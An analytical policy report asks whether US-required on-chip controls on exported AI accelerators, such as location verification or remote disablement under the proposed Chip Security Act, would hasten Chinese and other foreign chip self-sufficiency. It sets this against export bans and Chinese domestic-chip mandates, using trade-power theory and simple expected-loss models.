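# Do on-chip controls speed up foreign semiconductor self-sufficiency?

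## On-chip controls, export bans and domestic-chip mandates

An on-chip control is a function in a chip's hardware, firmware or driver software that lets an outside party verify, report or restrict the chip's location or use after sale. Since 2025, the United States Congress has been debating whether to require such controls on AI chips that American companies sell abroad, mainly to catch smuggling to China. Opponents cite cost, security and feasibility, and predict that foreign governments will respond by building their own chips.

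The claim is that if the United States requires on-chip controls on exported AI chips, other countries, especially China, will meet more of their chip needs from their own industry, and sooner, than they would have without the requirement. The main difficulty is estimating what would have happened without it. China was subsidising a domestic chip industry long before Congress considered on-chip controls, and the United States already barred sales of the best American chips to China. A rise in Chinese chip output after a control took effect would therefore prove little by itself.

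The chips in question are AI accelerators, which are built to train or run AI models by performing huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia, an American company, designs the ones most in demand, including the H200 and the newer Blackwell generation. Huawei designs the rival Ascend series in China. Nvidia owns no chip factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures Nvidia's most advanced processors with machines from suppliers such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. A handful of companies, most of them South Korean, supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor. A country can therefore be strong in chip design and still depend on other countries for factories, memory or tools.

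Three policies affect where a country gets its accelerators. An export ban is a US rule that forbids selling a class of chips or chipmaking tools to a country, or requires a licence that officials normally refuse. An on-chip control allows the sale but gives someone other than the owner some control over the chip afterwards. A domestic-chip mandate is an instruction from the buyer's government that its companies use locally designed or locally made chips or tools. China has issued such instructions, and has also made purchases of the H200, a foreign chip, depend on Chinese import permits. Any of the three policies could raise the share of its chips that a country makes itself.

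### Types of on-chip control

Proposals differ considerably in how much power they would give the US government over chips that foreign companies have already bought. Location verification, which checks whether a chip is where its buyer said it would be, gives the least. If the check fails, the government can investigate the reseller, impose penalties or refuse the next licence, but the chip keeps working.

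Ping-based location verification, the most debated version, relies on timing. A server at a known location sends the chip a request, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within two milliseconds puts the chip no more than 200 kilometres of cable away. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. The CAIS Action Fund, on its advocacy page for the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, states that the method is accurate to about 50 miles, that a software update would be enough, and that working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100.

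With usage reporting, the chip or its driver also sends out information about the chip's work, such as how many hours it runs, how many other chips it is linked to, and perhaps how large a model it is training. A government could use these reports to check whether a buyer was keeping to the conditions of its licence, but it could also learn things the buyer would rather keep private. CAIS Action Fund points out that operators already monitor each processor's power and temperature for maintenance, and that power patterns could reveal when a company is training a model.

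With geofencing, the control starts to act on the chip itself. The chip works normally inside an approved area and slows or stops outside it, so whoever sets the boundary decides where buyers may use the chips they own. An expiring licence works regardless of location, and the chip slows or stops unless it periodically receives a new digital authorisation. Washington could then withdraw a chip from use by telling the manufacturer not to renew its licence.

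Remote disablement is the ability to stop or slow a chip after delivery. Licences that expire are one form of it, and the most intrusive form is the kill switch, which works on command at any moment. A buyer of chips with either feature has to worry about its installed stock (the imported chips already running in the country) as well as its next order. An export ban on its own affects only new purchases.

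### The Chip Security Act

The main bill in Congress is at the mild end of this range. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have the Secretary of Commerce issue standards for "chip security mechanisms" on integrated circuits. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026 with support from both parties, by voice vote according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) and by 42–0 according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill was meant to keep exported chips from the Chinese military. A week before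 the vote, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, which gave the effort new urgency, according to the Bloomberg Government article.

The committee's definition of "chip security mechanism" covers software, firmware, hardware and physical security, such as periodic on-site audits. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims legal expertise, points out that inspections are one of about four options and that the Commerce Department chooses which to require. This reading looks right. Sending an inspector to count servers in a data centre is not an on-chip control, so Congress could pass the act, and Commerce could carry it out in full, without adding any new function to a chip.

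Huizenga offered a later variant, dated 28 June 2026, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) lists the options: audits or inventories at the approved site; attestations by an American company, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, that every chip is accounted for; pings to a trusted server; or any other method that Commerce finds convincing. Commerce could require different mechanisms for different regions and parties. The requirement would cover data-centre chips going to any foreign country, including allies, but not chips inside the United States. It would apply when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a country, so it would not cover most chips already installed, although Commerce would gain a separate power to verify where exported chips are and to keep a register of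 them.

The deadlines are later than in the first version. The first two columns below follow Rehman, who assumes, without evidence, that industry pressure caused the change.

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanisms required | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| Rule on reporting diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year | One year; reporting duty optional |
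| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | Two years |
| If Commerce finds stronger mechanisms appropriate | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |

The June amendment is also softer on verification. The committee text called for it "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas the amendment calls for it only as far as it fits recommendations that Commerce itself would write in the first 210 days.

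The amendment does not direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches, but it does not ban them either. Under its rules of construction, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or to mandate location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. Supporters slightly overstate this protection. CAIS Action Fund quotes the same words about kill switches from the bill and concludes that it "explicitly forbids" them. However, another clause leaves Commerce's other export-control enforcement powers intact, and nothing in the section stops a manufacturer from building in a kill switch voluntarily. The text limits what this act requires, but it does not assure foreign buyers that a later act won't require kill switches.

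Two less noticed provisions deal with foreign competition. Commerce would have to assess every year how competitive foreign accelerators are with American ones. It could waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and that foreign chips outside the rules were available in significant quantities. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice of any waiver and a quantitative justification for it. Commerce would also have to report any recommendations for more flexible export controls on chips that carry the mechanisms. The drafters therefore allowed for the possibility that controls would drive buyers to other suppliers, as well as the possibility that they would let Washington permit wider sales.

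The feasibility of chip tracking is in less doubt than the industry's public position suggests. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had assured him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Foster wants the bill to pass. However, CAIS Action Fund also quotes Nvidia describing software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop".

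The act's best route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three chip measures into the version for fiscal 2027. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objection. The defence bill was also contested in Congress, over the war in Iran rather than chips. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, a week after Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

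Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the chip bills were still under consideration, and the head of one advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of them would pass at no more than 65 per cent. The same day, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three to the annual defense bill. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, his was the last approval that the leaders needed. The resulting text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. A short dispatch the next day from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), mentions the text's limits on chip sales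 to China but not the Chip Security Act, which is weak evidence in either direction. Scott's approval makes it likely that the act is in the package, but these accounts do not confirm it.

As of 9 December 2026, no general US rule required exporters to put an on-chip control on an AI accelerator. The text of the defence bill had just been published and was not yet law. If it became law that month with its one-year deadline intact, the basic requirement could come as late as December 2027. The closest existing measure is commercial. Faisal reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States (companies that rent out AI computing power) to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

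### US export bans since October 2022

The bans have a much longer record. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences, which it would normally refuse, to sell China chips above set levels of computing performance and data speed between chips. The same rules covered many tools for making advanced chips. Nvidia could no longer freely sell its A100 and H100 in China, so it designed the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips. In October 2023 Commerce dropped the link-speed test and used total performance and performance per unit of chip area instead, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20. In December 2024 Commerce extended the controls to more chipmaking tools and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that accelerators need.

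After that, US policy was less consistent. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have capped accelerator sales to most of the world, but the Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. In April 2025 Washington required a licence for the H20 too, which halted sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and that same month China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing H200 licence applications case by case instead of presuming refusal.

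Faisal reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips had brought in $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter. The defence bill would tighten the ban again. RIA Novosti quotes a provision that would limit shipments of certain chips to China and Macau to 50 per cent of the volume going to end users in the United States. It also reports a provision that would require Commerce to refuse all licences to export the most advanced chips to companies in countries of concern, including China, Russia and Iran.

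The two bills being negotiated alongside the Chip Security Act are bans. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, target Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. Of the three bills, only the Chip Security Act would require location or inventory checks on chips after a lawful export.

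### Self-sufficiency and the added effect

Arguments about on-chip controls, export bans and domestic-chip mandates tend to conflate three outcomes: a country refuses American chips, buys another country's chips, or makes its own. Self-sufficiency is the share of the chips a country uses that are designed and made domestically, and the three outcomes affect it differently.

Suppose a country uses 100 accelerators a year, 40 made at home and 60 American. If it refuses 40 of the American chips and does without them, its self-sufficiency rises from 40 to 67 per cent, even though its factories make no more chips. If it buys those 40 from a third country instead, American sales fall by two-thirds and self-sufficiency stays at 40 per cent. Critics of on-chip controls are warning about a third case, in which the country's own companies supply the missing 40 and self-sufficiency rises to 80 per cent.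 A self-sufficiency percentage therefore needs a production figure beside it, and a fall in Nvidia's sales is not evidence of self-sufficiency.

For countries other than China, the middle case may matter most. A Gulf state that switched from Nvidia to Huawei would be no more self-sufficient, although its money would help a Chinese company grow.

A single percentage can also hide foreign links in the supply chain. An accelerator designed by a Chinese company, made in a Taiwanese factory and fitted with South Korean memory is domestic only in design. Even a chip made in a Chinese factory may depend on Dutch and Japanese machines. Design, manufacturing, memory and tools therefore each need a separate figure.

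The quantity at issue is the added effect: the change in self-sufficiency that on-chip controls cause beyond what bans and mandates would have caused anyway. In symbols, for a given date *t*,

added effect(*t*) = *S*₁(*t*) − *S*₀(*t*),

where *S*₁ is self-sufficiency in a world with the controls and *S*₀ is self-sufficiency in the same world without them. Suppose a country's share climbs from 40 to 60 per cent in the three years after a control takes effect. If it would have reached 57 per cent regardless, the added effect is three percentage points, and at that pace the control has brought the 60 per cent mark forward by about six months. Someone who credited the control with the whole 20 points would be out by a factor of nearly seven.

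Nobody can observe *S*₀, and it is easy to estimate badly. Controls might change bans and mandates, so the comparison has to let each government do what it would really have done with and without controls, rather than hold its policies fixed. If an American control frightened Beijing into a stricter mandate, the extra chips that followed would count toward the added effect. If a control persuaded Washington to relax a ban, and Chinese companies bought Nvidia chips they would otherwise have replaced with Huawei's, that would reduce the added effect. Estimating *S*₀ therefore takes judgment about politics as well as about chips.

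The baseline matters just as much. Almost any control looks like a push towards self-sufficiency when compared with unrestricted trade, but a sale with a location check seems to ease that push when compared with a complete ban. The realistic baseline for China lies between the two and has moved several times since 2022. Congress may soon move it again. If the three chip bills become law together, the same statute will impose a tighter ban and the first mandatory verification rule, and a simple before-and-after comparison of Chinese chip production will measure their combined effect.

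## How a control in an imported chip could change a country's incentives

An on-chip control can change what a country builds even if nobody ever uses the control. New chip designs and factories take years, so a government that fears losing its imports has to start on replacements while the imports are still arriving. Economists and political scientists have studied such anticipation since the 1940s, mostly in trade and finance. Their theories apply fairly easily to export bans, but applying them to on-chip controls takes an extra step because these controls can affect chips a country has already bought.

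### Trade dependence as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) is the founding work on how trade adds to a state's power, and Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours is a central case. Hirschman identified two effects. Under the supply effect, a country strengthens itself through what it imports, for example by stockpiling materials it would need in a war. Under the influence effect, it gains power over its partners because it could stop trading with them. This power is greater when a partner gains more from the trade and would find it harder to trade elsewhere. Hirschman assumed that governments can interrupt trade when they choose, and he expected vulnerable countries to avoid depending on any single great power. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) quotes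 him calling this "an elementary defensive principle of the smaller trading countries".

A commentary on interest.co.nz lists stockpiles of rare earths and the drive for semiconductor self-sufficiency as present-day examples of the supply effect. Stockpiling works well against an export ban, since chips bought before the ban keep running, but it does not work against remote disablement, because the foreign government can switch off the stockpiled chips. Remote disablement therefore removes one of the cheaper alternatives to building a chip industry.

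Hirschman wrote mainly about pairs of countries. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) extends the argument to networks. Farrell and Newman observe that networks of finance, communication and production tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because newcomers connect to whatever is already well connected. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and domestic institutions able to use that authority. It can collect information from whatever passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Bentham's design for a prison where one guard can watch every inmate. It can also deny others the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

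A state may be able to gather information through a network (the panopticon effect) but not cut other countries off from it (the chokepoint effect), or the reverse. The United States and its allies did both with SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international transfers. On the internet, Washington gathered enormous amounts of information but had no institutions for making American companies cut other countries off. In chip policy, location verification and usage reporting fall under the panopticon effect, and bans and remote disablement fall under the chokepoint effect. Nvidia is the hub, and the Commerce Department's licensing system is the institution that can make it cut other countries off.

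Farrell and Newman expect states that fear becoming targets to isolate themselves from a network or try to reshape it, but only once staying does them more harm than good. One of their examples is ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that the United States cut off from its suppliers in 2018. The Chinese government appears to have responded by rethinking its reliance on foreign chips. Surveillance seems to have had a milder effect. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosure of American spying on internet traffic led to political uproar and some legal reform. A comparison between such different industries is weak evidence, but it suggests that states will tolerate being watched for longer than they will tolerate the threat of being cut off. Farrell and Newman admit that their theory does not predict precisely what any given rival will do.

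The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger turned the same concern into a formal model in which the order of moves matters. Every government first sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own firms. A dominant country, the hegemon, then threatens to cut foreign firms off from its inputs unless they pay it or change their behaviour. Production comes last, and no government can build an alternative after the hegemon makes its threat.

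Let *V* be what a firm earns with the hegemon's inputs and *V*ᵒ what it earns without them. The firm will accept a demand that costs it *T* only if *V* − *T* ≥ *V*ᵒ, so the hegemon can extract at most *V* − *V*ᵒ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's firms earn 100 with American chips and 60 without. Washington can demand concessions worth 40, leaving the firms with 60. If their government has already raised the fallback to 70 by funding domestic chips, the firms keep 70, even if they still buy American chips. If better American chips raised the 100 to 110, the firms would gain nothing, because Washington could take the extra 10 as well. A domestic chip industry can therefore be worth having even when its products are worse and few people use them.

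In the basic version of the model, which concerns payment systems, every country cuts itself off from the hegemon completely, and every country would have been better off with no hegemon and no defensive policies. Clayton and colleagues call this outcome extreme. It depends on the hegemon extracting the whole gain from trade, and on economies of scale, since a payment system becomes more useful as more firms join. If one firm's choices had no effect on prices or on anyone else's productivity, the government in their general model would have no reason to intervene. AI accelerators look closer to payment systems than to that case, because a domestic accelerator gets more software as more companies use it, and factories get better with practice.

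The hegemon can do better by committing to take only a small fraction of what foreign firms earn. Other countries then have less reason to cut themselves off, so the hegemon collects something instead of nothing. In the example above, a commitment to take 10 would leave the firms with 90, far more than their fallback. This implies that a narrow control on chips might keep buyers with American suppliers if they believe its limits, while an open-ended control would push them towards alternatives. Convincing buyers that the limits will last is the hard part, because a later Congress could remove them.

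The model also helps with the question of how far a country would go. Suppose the hegemon supplies a share *ω* of a country's imports of some input and then withdraws. The cost of the country's imported supply rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *ω*))^(1/(*σ* − 1)),

where *σ* measures how easily one foreign supplier's product replaces another's. Clayton and colleagues set *σ* at 6 for goods and non-financial services. At that value, losing a supplier with 95 per cent of the market raises the cost by 82 per cent, and losing one with 85 per cent raises it by 46 per cent. If *σ* were only 2, which may be nearer the truth for accelerators in the short run, the cost would rise twentyfold in the first case and less than sevenfold in the second. A small alternative supplier thus gives a lot of protection.

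A country that dislikes on-chip controls may want a second source much more than it wants self-sufficiency, which weakens the simplest version of the critics' claim. A Gulf state, for example, could protect itself considerably by buying a tenth of its accelerators from another supplier. But China needs far more chips than a small second supplier could provide and has few foreign alternatives to American designs, so its second source has to be mostly domestic.

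### Fear, scarcity and political use

These theories mostly describe fear, but a control could also raise self-sufficiency in two other ways. Better enforcement could make chips scarcer by removing smuggled ones from the market, and officials who already favour domestic chips could use the control to argue for them.

A country that imports chips with on-chip controls may fear being cut off or watched, and engineers who favour such controls take both fears seriously. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a separate processor to AI chips that could produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done or will do. They want rival states to trust this processor, and much of their report concerns why those states would not. One reason is that an expert reviewing a finished design may miss a backdoor planted during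 the design process. They cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They also warn that if one bloc designed the mechanism that issues operating licences, deliberate flaws in it might let that bloc restrict another's chips in unexpected ways.

Aarne and Petrie's remedies for reassuring a suspicious buyer are demanding. Rival states could design the security parts together and justify each choice to one another, or each bloc could supply its own security processor, with the chip locking down whenever the two processors disagreed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the idea would still be workable if this duplication raised the overhead from 5 to 10 per cent. A unilateral American rule that relied on an American company's software would give foreign governments much less reassurance.

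An on-chip control can create scarcity by reducing the supply of chips that a country gets despite a ban. If Chinese companies are running smuggled Nvidia processors and verification makes smuggling harder, some of them will have to rent computing power abroad, use less of it, or buy Chinese chips. This can happen even if nobody fears the control itself. A control creates little scarcity in a country that is allowed to buy American chips, since its companies have little reason to smuggle.

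In any country that imports accelerators, companies that want the best chips compete for influence with officials who want a domestic industry. Those officials can use an on-chip control to argue for one even if the control doesn't work and the threat isn't serious. Farrell and Newman expect a state's ability to resist pressure to depend partly on its independence from businesses that profit from the existing network. If a function in an American chip reports to an American server, those businesses will find it harder to argue for imports, even if the function is harmless.

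China's reaction to earlier US measures shows that an argument of this kind can matter even when the policy it supports is already in place. In its account of Huawei's return to advanced smartphones, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the US controls on ZTE in 2018 and on Huawei in 2019 a landmark for China's national security community. Semiconductor self-sufficiency was already a top industrial policy before those controls. However, both measures cut off supplies, and a location check would give Chinese officials a weaker argument for self-sufficiency.

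Each channel should produce different evidence. If buyers fear the control, they should pay extra for older chips without it or demand to inspect the firmware. If chips become scarce, black-market prices should rise and orders for domestic chips should follow. If officials are using the control for political purposes, they should issue instructions before any control is running, or instructions that also cover chips without one. In practice the channels will overlap, since an official can cite a real fear for a political purpose.

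### A flow-and-stock model

A little arithmetic shows how a ban and a disablement function create pressure in different ways. Let *F* be the number of accelerators a country expects to import in a year, and *q* the probability that a ban will stop them. Let *S* be the number of imported chips already running that carry a disablement function, and *d* the probability that someone will use it that year. (*S* here is a number of chips, not the self-sufficiency share in the earlier formula.) The country's expected loss is

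*qF* + *dS*.

The formula assumes that a ban stops the whole flow, that disablement stops the whole controlled stock, and that an old chip is worth as much as a new one. Its probabilities should be those the buyer's government believes, even if Washington intends something different. Chips sold before the control existed do not count in *S*.

In this illustrative example, the country imports 1 million chips a year and has 2 million controlled chips running, except in the last row, where the number running has grown.

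| Case | *q* | *d* | Expected loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of a ban only | 20% | 0 | 200,000 chips |
| Same threat, plus disablement | 20% | 5% | 300,000 chips |
| Smaller threat of a ban, in exchange for disablement | 5% | 5% | 150,000 chips |
| Same exchange, with 4 million controlled chips | 5% | 5% | 250,000 chips |

If a disablement function is added and the threat of a ban stays the same, the pressure toward self-sufficiency rises by half. If the country accepts the function in return for more dependable sales, the pressure falls by a quarter. Opponents of on-chip controls tend to have the first case in mind, while supporters who want to replace bans with controls tend to think of the second.

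The condition for such a trade to lower the pressure follows directly. Write *q*₀ for the probability of a ban before the trade and *q*₁ for the probability after it. The expected loss falls if *q*₁*F* + *dS* is less than *q*₀*F*, or

(*q*₀ − *q*₁)*F* > *dS*.

Exchanging a lower risk of a ban for some risk of disablement helps when the fall in the probability of a ban, times the yearly flow, exceeds the probability of disablement times the controlled stock. In the table's third row, the left side is 150,000 and the right side is 100,000, so the exchange helps. Dividing both sides by *F* gives *q*₀ − *q*₁ > *d*(*S*/*F*), where *S*/*F* is the controlled stock measured in years of imports. With two years' imports installed, the risk of a ban must fall by more than two percentage points for each percentage point of disablement risk.

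That ratio changes over time. When a control first takes effect, *S* is close to zero and the trade looks good for the buyer. Every later shipment adds to the stock that Washington could switch off. In the example, the gain is gone by the time the controlled stock reaches 3 million, and at 4 million the country is worse off than before the trade, as the last row shows. A government deciding whether to fund a factory that will open in five years should use the stock it expects to have then. A control that at first reduces the pressure to become self-sufficient could therefore increase it later, even if Washington changes no policy.

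A company choosing its next accelerator faces the same risk over a longer period. If a chip should last five years and has a 5 per cent chance of being disabled each year, the chance that it is disabled within those five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Even a small yearly risk can justify paying more for a domestic chip or accepting a slower one.

Comparing expected losses also makes the trade look better than it is, because governments consider one disaster worse than several small setbacks with the same average loss. Washington would be most likely to disable chips in the same crisis in which it banned new sales. Before the trade in the example, the country faced a 20 per cent chance of losing 1 million chips. After it, if the ban and the disabling always happened together, the country would face a 5 per cent chance of losing 3 million. Suppose the harm grows with the square of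 the loss, so that losing three times as many chips is nine times as bad. The expected harm then rises from 0.20 to 0.45. If the ban and the disabling were independent, it would still rise, to 0.26. A cautious government could therefore refuse a trade that lowers its expected loss or, if it had to accept one, spend more on its own chip industry.

China's position also differs from the example. The United States already refuses to sell it the best accelerators, so for those chips *q* is close to 100 per cent and the lawful controlled stock is zero. Adding a disablement function to them would not increase either term. The function would matter for weaker chips that China is allowed to buy, or for better ones if the United States resumed sales.

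### Location verification without disablement

If a control can only report where a chip is, *d* is zero and the term *dS* disappears. Verification instead affects the number of smuggled chips that arrive, which the formula has so far left out. Let *M* be the number of chips smuggled into the country each year and *v* the share that verification would stop. The full expression becomes

*qF* + *dS* + *vM*.

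The new term, *vM*, counts the chips that buyers lose every year the control works and have to replace or do without. The other two terms measure what a government might lose in a crisis, and its response to them is a form of insurance. To use invented figures again, if 200,000 chips were smuggled each year and verification stopped half of them, the loss would be 100,000 chips. That equals the expected loss from a 5 per cent chance that a stock of 2 million would be disabled.

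The value of *v* is disputed. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, quotes an analyst, Sanders, who believes that location verification could reduce smuggling to negligible levels, which would put *v* near 1. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are more cautious. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner in an October 2026 interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that verification would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evading it, but that the amount of smuggling it would deter is "unknowable". He thinks enforcement cannot stop all smuggling and should aim to break up the large rings. His view seems sounder, because officials usually learn from a failed location check that a chip has been diverted only after it has arrived, and the chip keeps working for whoever has it.

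Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China over 2024 and 2025. Losing that many chips would raise China's self-sufficiency percentage simply by cutting imports, but it would raise production only if Chinese factories had the capacity to make more.

Verification could also raise or lower *q*. If the checks exposed widespread diversion through a reseller in some country, Washington might restrict sales there. If they showed that chips were not being diverted, officials would have a reason to allow more sales. For a Gulf state that does not smuggle chips, this effect on future licences may be the most important thing about verification, and it could well make the state more willing to depend on American chips.

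This assumes that buyers believe *d* is zero. A company that can add location checks to a chip through a software update can probably add other functions the same way, and a suspicious government will assume that it might. With 2 million controlled chips running, each percentage point that buyers add to their estimate of *d* adds 20,000 chips to the expected loss. Location verification then also acts as a weaker threat of disablement. The difference between the two policies is still large, but it depends on buyers' trust, which the chip's design alone cannot guarantee.

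### The saturation argument

Supporters of on-chip controls can accept everything above and still deny that the controls would do much to speed up China's push for self-sufficiency. They can argue that a state already investing in chips as fast as it can has no way to respond to more pressure. The model can include this limit if a country's effort rises with its expected loss only up to a ceiling set by money, engineers and machines. If existing bans have already pushed the country to that ceiling, raising its expected loss from 200,000 chips to 300,000 would not increase its effort.

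If an expected loss of 150,000 chips would still keep the country at its ceiling, this argument also implies that trading bans for controls would not slow its chip programme. Anyone who says new controls won't speed up the programme because the country is already at its ceiling therefore can't expect the trade to bring the relief its supporters hope for, unless it is generous enough to bring the pressure well below the ceiling.

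There is decent evidence that China was working hard toward semiconductor self-sufficiency before the United States gave it much reason to. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that AMEC, a Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, received funding from the state's "Big Fund" in 2015, and that policy support for the industry came before any serious modern attempt to restrict China's chip factories. It also finds that China made its greatest progress in sectors without export controls. This is evidence against the view that outside pressure explains most of the growth, although the United States may have chosen to restrict the sectors where progress was hardest anyway.

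A government that already treats chip self-sufficiency as a top priority can still increase its effort, as China apparently did after US actions in 2018 and 2022. If China had been at its limit in 2018, the ZTE affair could not have prompted the reconsideration that Farrell and Newman describe. In 2022, Washington restricted advanced chips and tools much more broadly. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that these controls "clearly accelerated" a drive that was already under way, and CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes an "all-out" government-backed effort in response.

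China may no longer have the room it had in 2022 to raise accelerator output within a year or two. If Chinese factories cannot get enough good machines, more money won't produce many more accelerators soon. But this doesn't prove that an effort described as "all-out" has reached its limit, and extra effort could raise output later.

Private buyers are one group that could still do more to replace foreign chips. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) compares a hegemon that threatens firms with one that threatens their government. Its example is pressure on a small European country to give up Huawei's technology, which becomes more useful as more firms adopt it. A firm that gives it up considers its own loss but not the loss to other users. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a Chinese company deciding whether to move its AI software from Nvidia's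 chips to Huawei's. The company pays for the move, but part of the benefit goes to later users, who find better tools and fewer bugs. Left alone, companies will therefore switch less than their government would like. A control that made Nvidia's chips feel riskier could lead some of them to switch, even if the state had no money left to spend.

According to American Affairs, a policy journal, virtually all of the leading Chinese chip factories and memory makers are already testing and developing domestic equipment, even where they can still buy Western machines. They plan to start with older manufacturing processes and move to more advanced ones over several years, using Western tools in the meantime. As the theory predicts, these buyers are acting on the fear of a future cut-off. However, they are buying factory equipment, and companies that train AI models have more to lose from an inferior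 chip.

Budgets and political priorities can also change. Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, calls Chinese chip policy a "relentless steamroller", but shortly before the five-year plan for 2026–2030 was adopted, it also described the plan as an updated roadmap for semiconductors and AI chips. A government that revises its targets every five years has regular chances to raise them. It can also shift money within a fixed budget. Disabling foreign accelerators would strengthen the case for funding companies that design Chinese ones, perhaps at the expense of memory or chipmaking tools. Self-sufficiency could then rise in design but stall elsewhere.

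The saturation argument is therefore reasonable when applied to how many more accelerators China could make in the first year or two after a control took effect, but weak as a prediction of what its companies and officials would do over five or ten years. Supporters can make little use of it for countries that have barely begun to invest, because those countries are far from a ceiling.

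## What opponents and supporters of chip controls predict

Opponents and supporters of the Chip Security Act both believe that blunt American restrictions push foreign buyers towards other suppliers. Opponents see location checks as one of those restrictions, while supporters expect the checks to let the US government avoid worse ones. Neither side says how many extra chips China or anyone else would make, or by when, so their forecasts will be hard to check. The forecasts' value as evidence depends on the reasoning and data behind them, and on what each forecaster stands to gain.

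### CSIS on Beijing's response and rival suppliers

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a response to the original May 2025 bill, makes the opponents' case most fully. CSIS doesn't sell chips and shares the bill's aim of stopping diversion to China, but it would rather strengthen the Commerce Department's investigators. It expects Beijing to call even limited tracking American overreach and use it to argue for Chinese chips. As a precedent, it notes that Beijing cited earlier export controls to justify large investments in Biren and Moore Threads, two Chinese chip designers.

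Beijing probably would make that argument, but it can already point to the earlier controls, which restricted sales. A tracking rule would give it only one more talking point. CSIS does not estimate how much extra money or how many extra orders this would bring, which is what matters for China's output.

CSIS also predicts that buyers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe will look for suppliers that seem more neutral. It expects companies in countries such as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit, but concedes that technical superiority would not be the reason. It does not name any company in those countries whose accelerators rival Nvidia's. Even if the prediction came true, most of these buyers would be no more self-sufficient, because they would be switching from one foreign supplier to another.

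The support for this second prediction is an analogy to fighter jets, with no figures on demand for chips. CSIS says Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying the American F-35, partly because of US control through its embedded software. But CSIS also lists rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy as reasons, and doesn't try to separate their effects. An air force also has to worry about losing the use of its planes in a war, which is closer to a fear that chips could be disabled remotely than to a fear of location checks.

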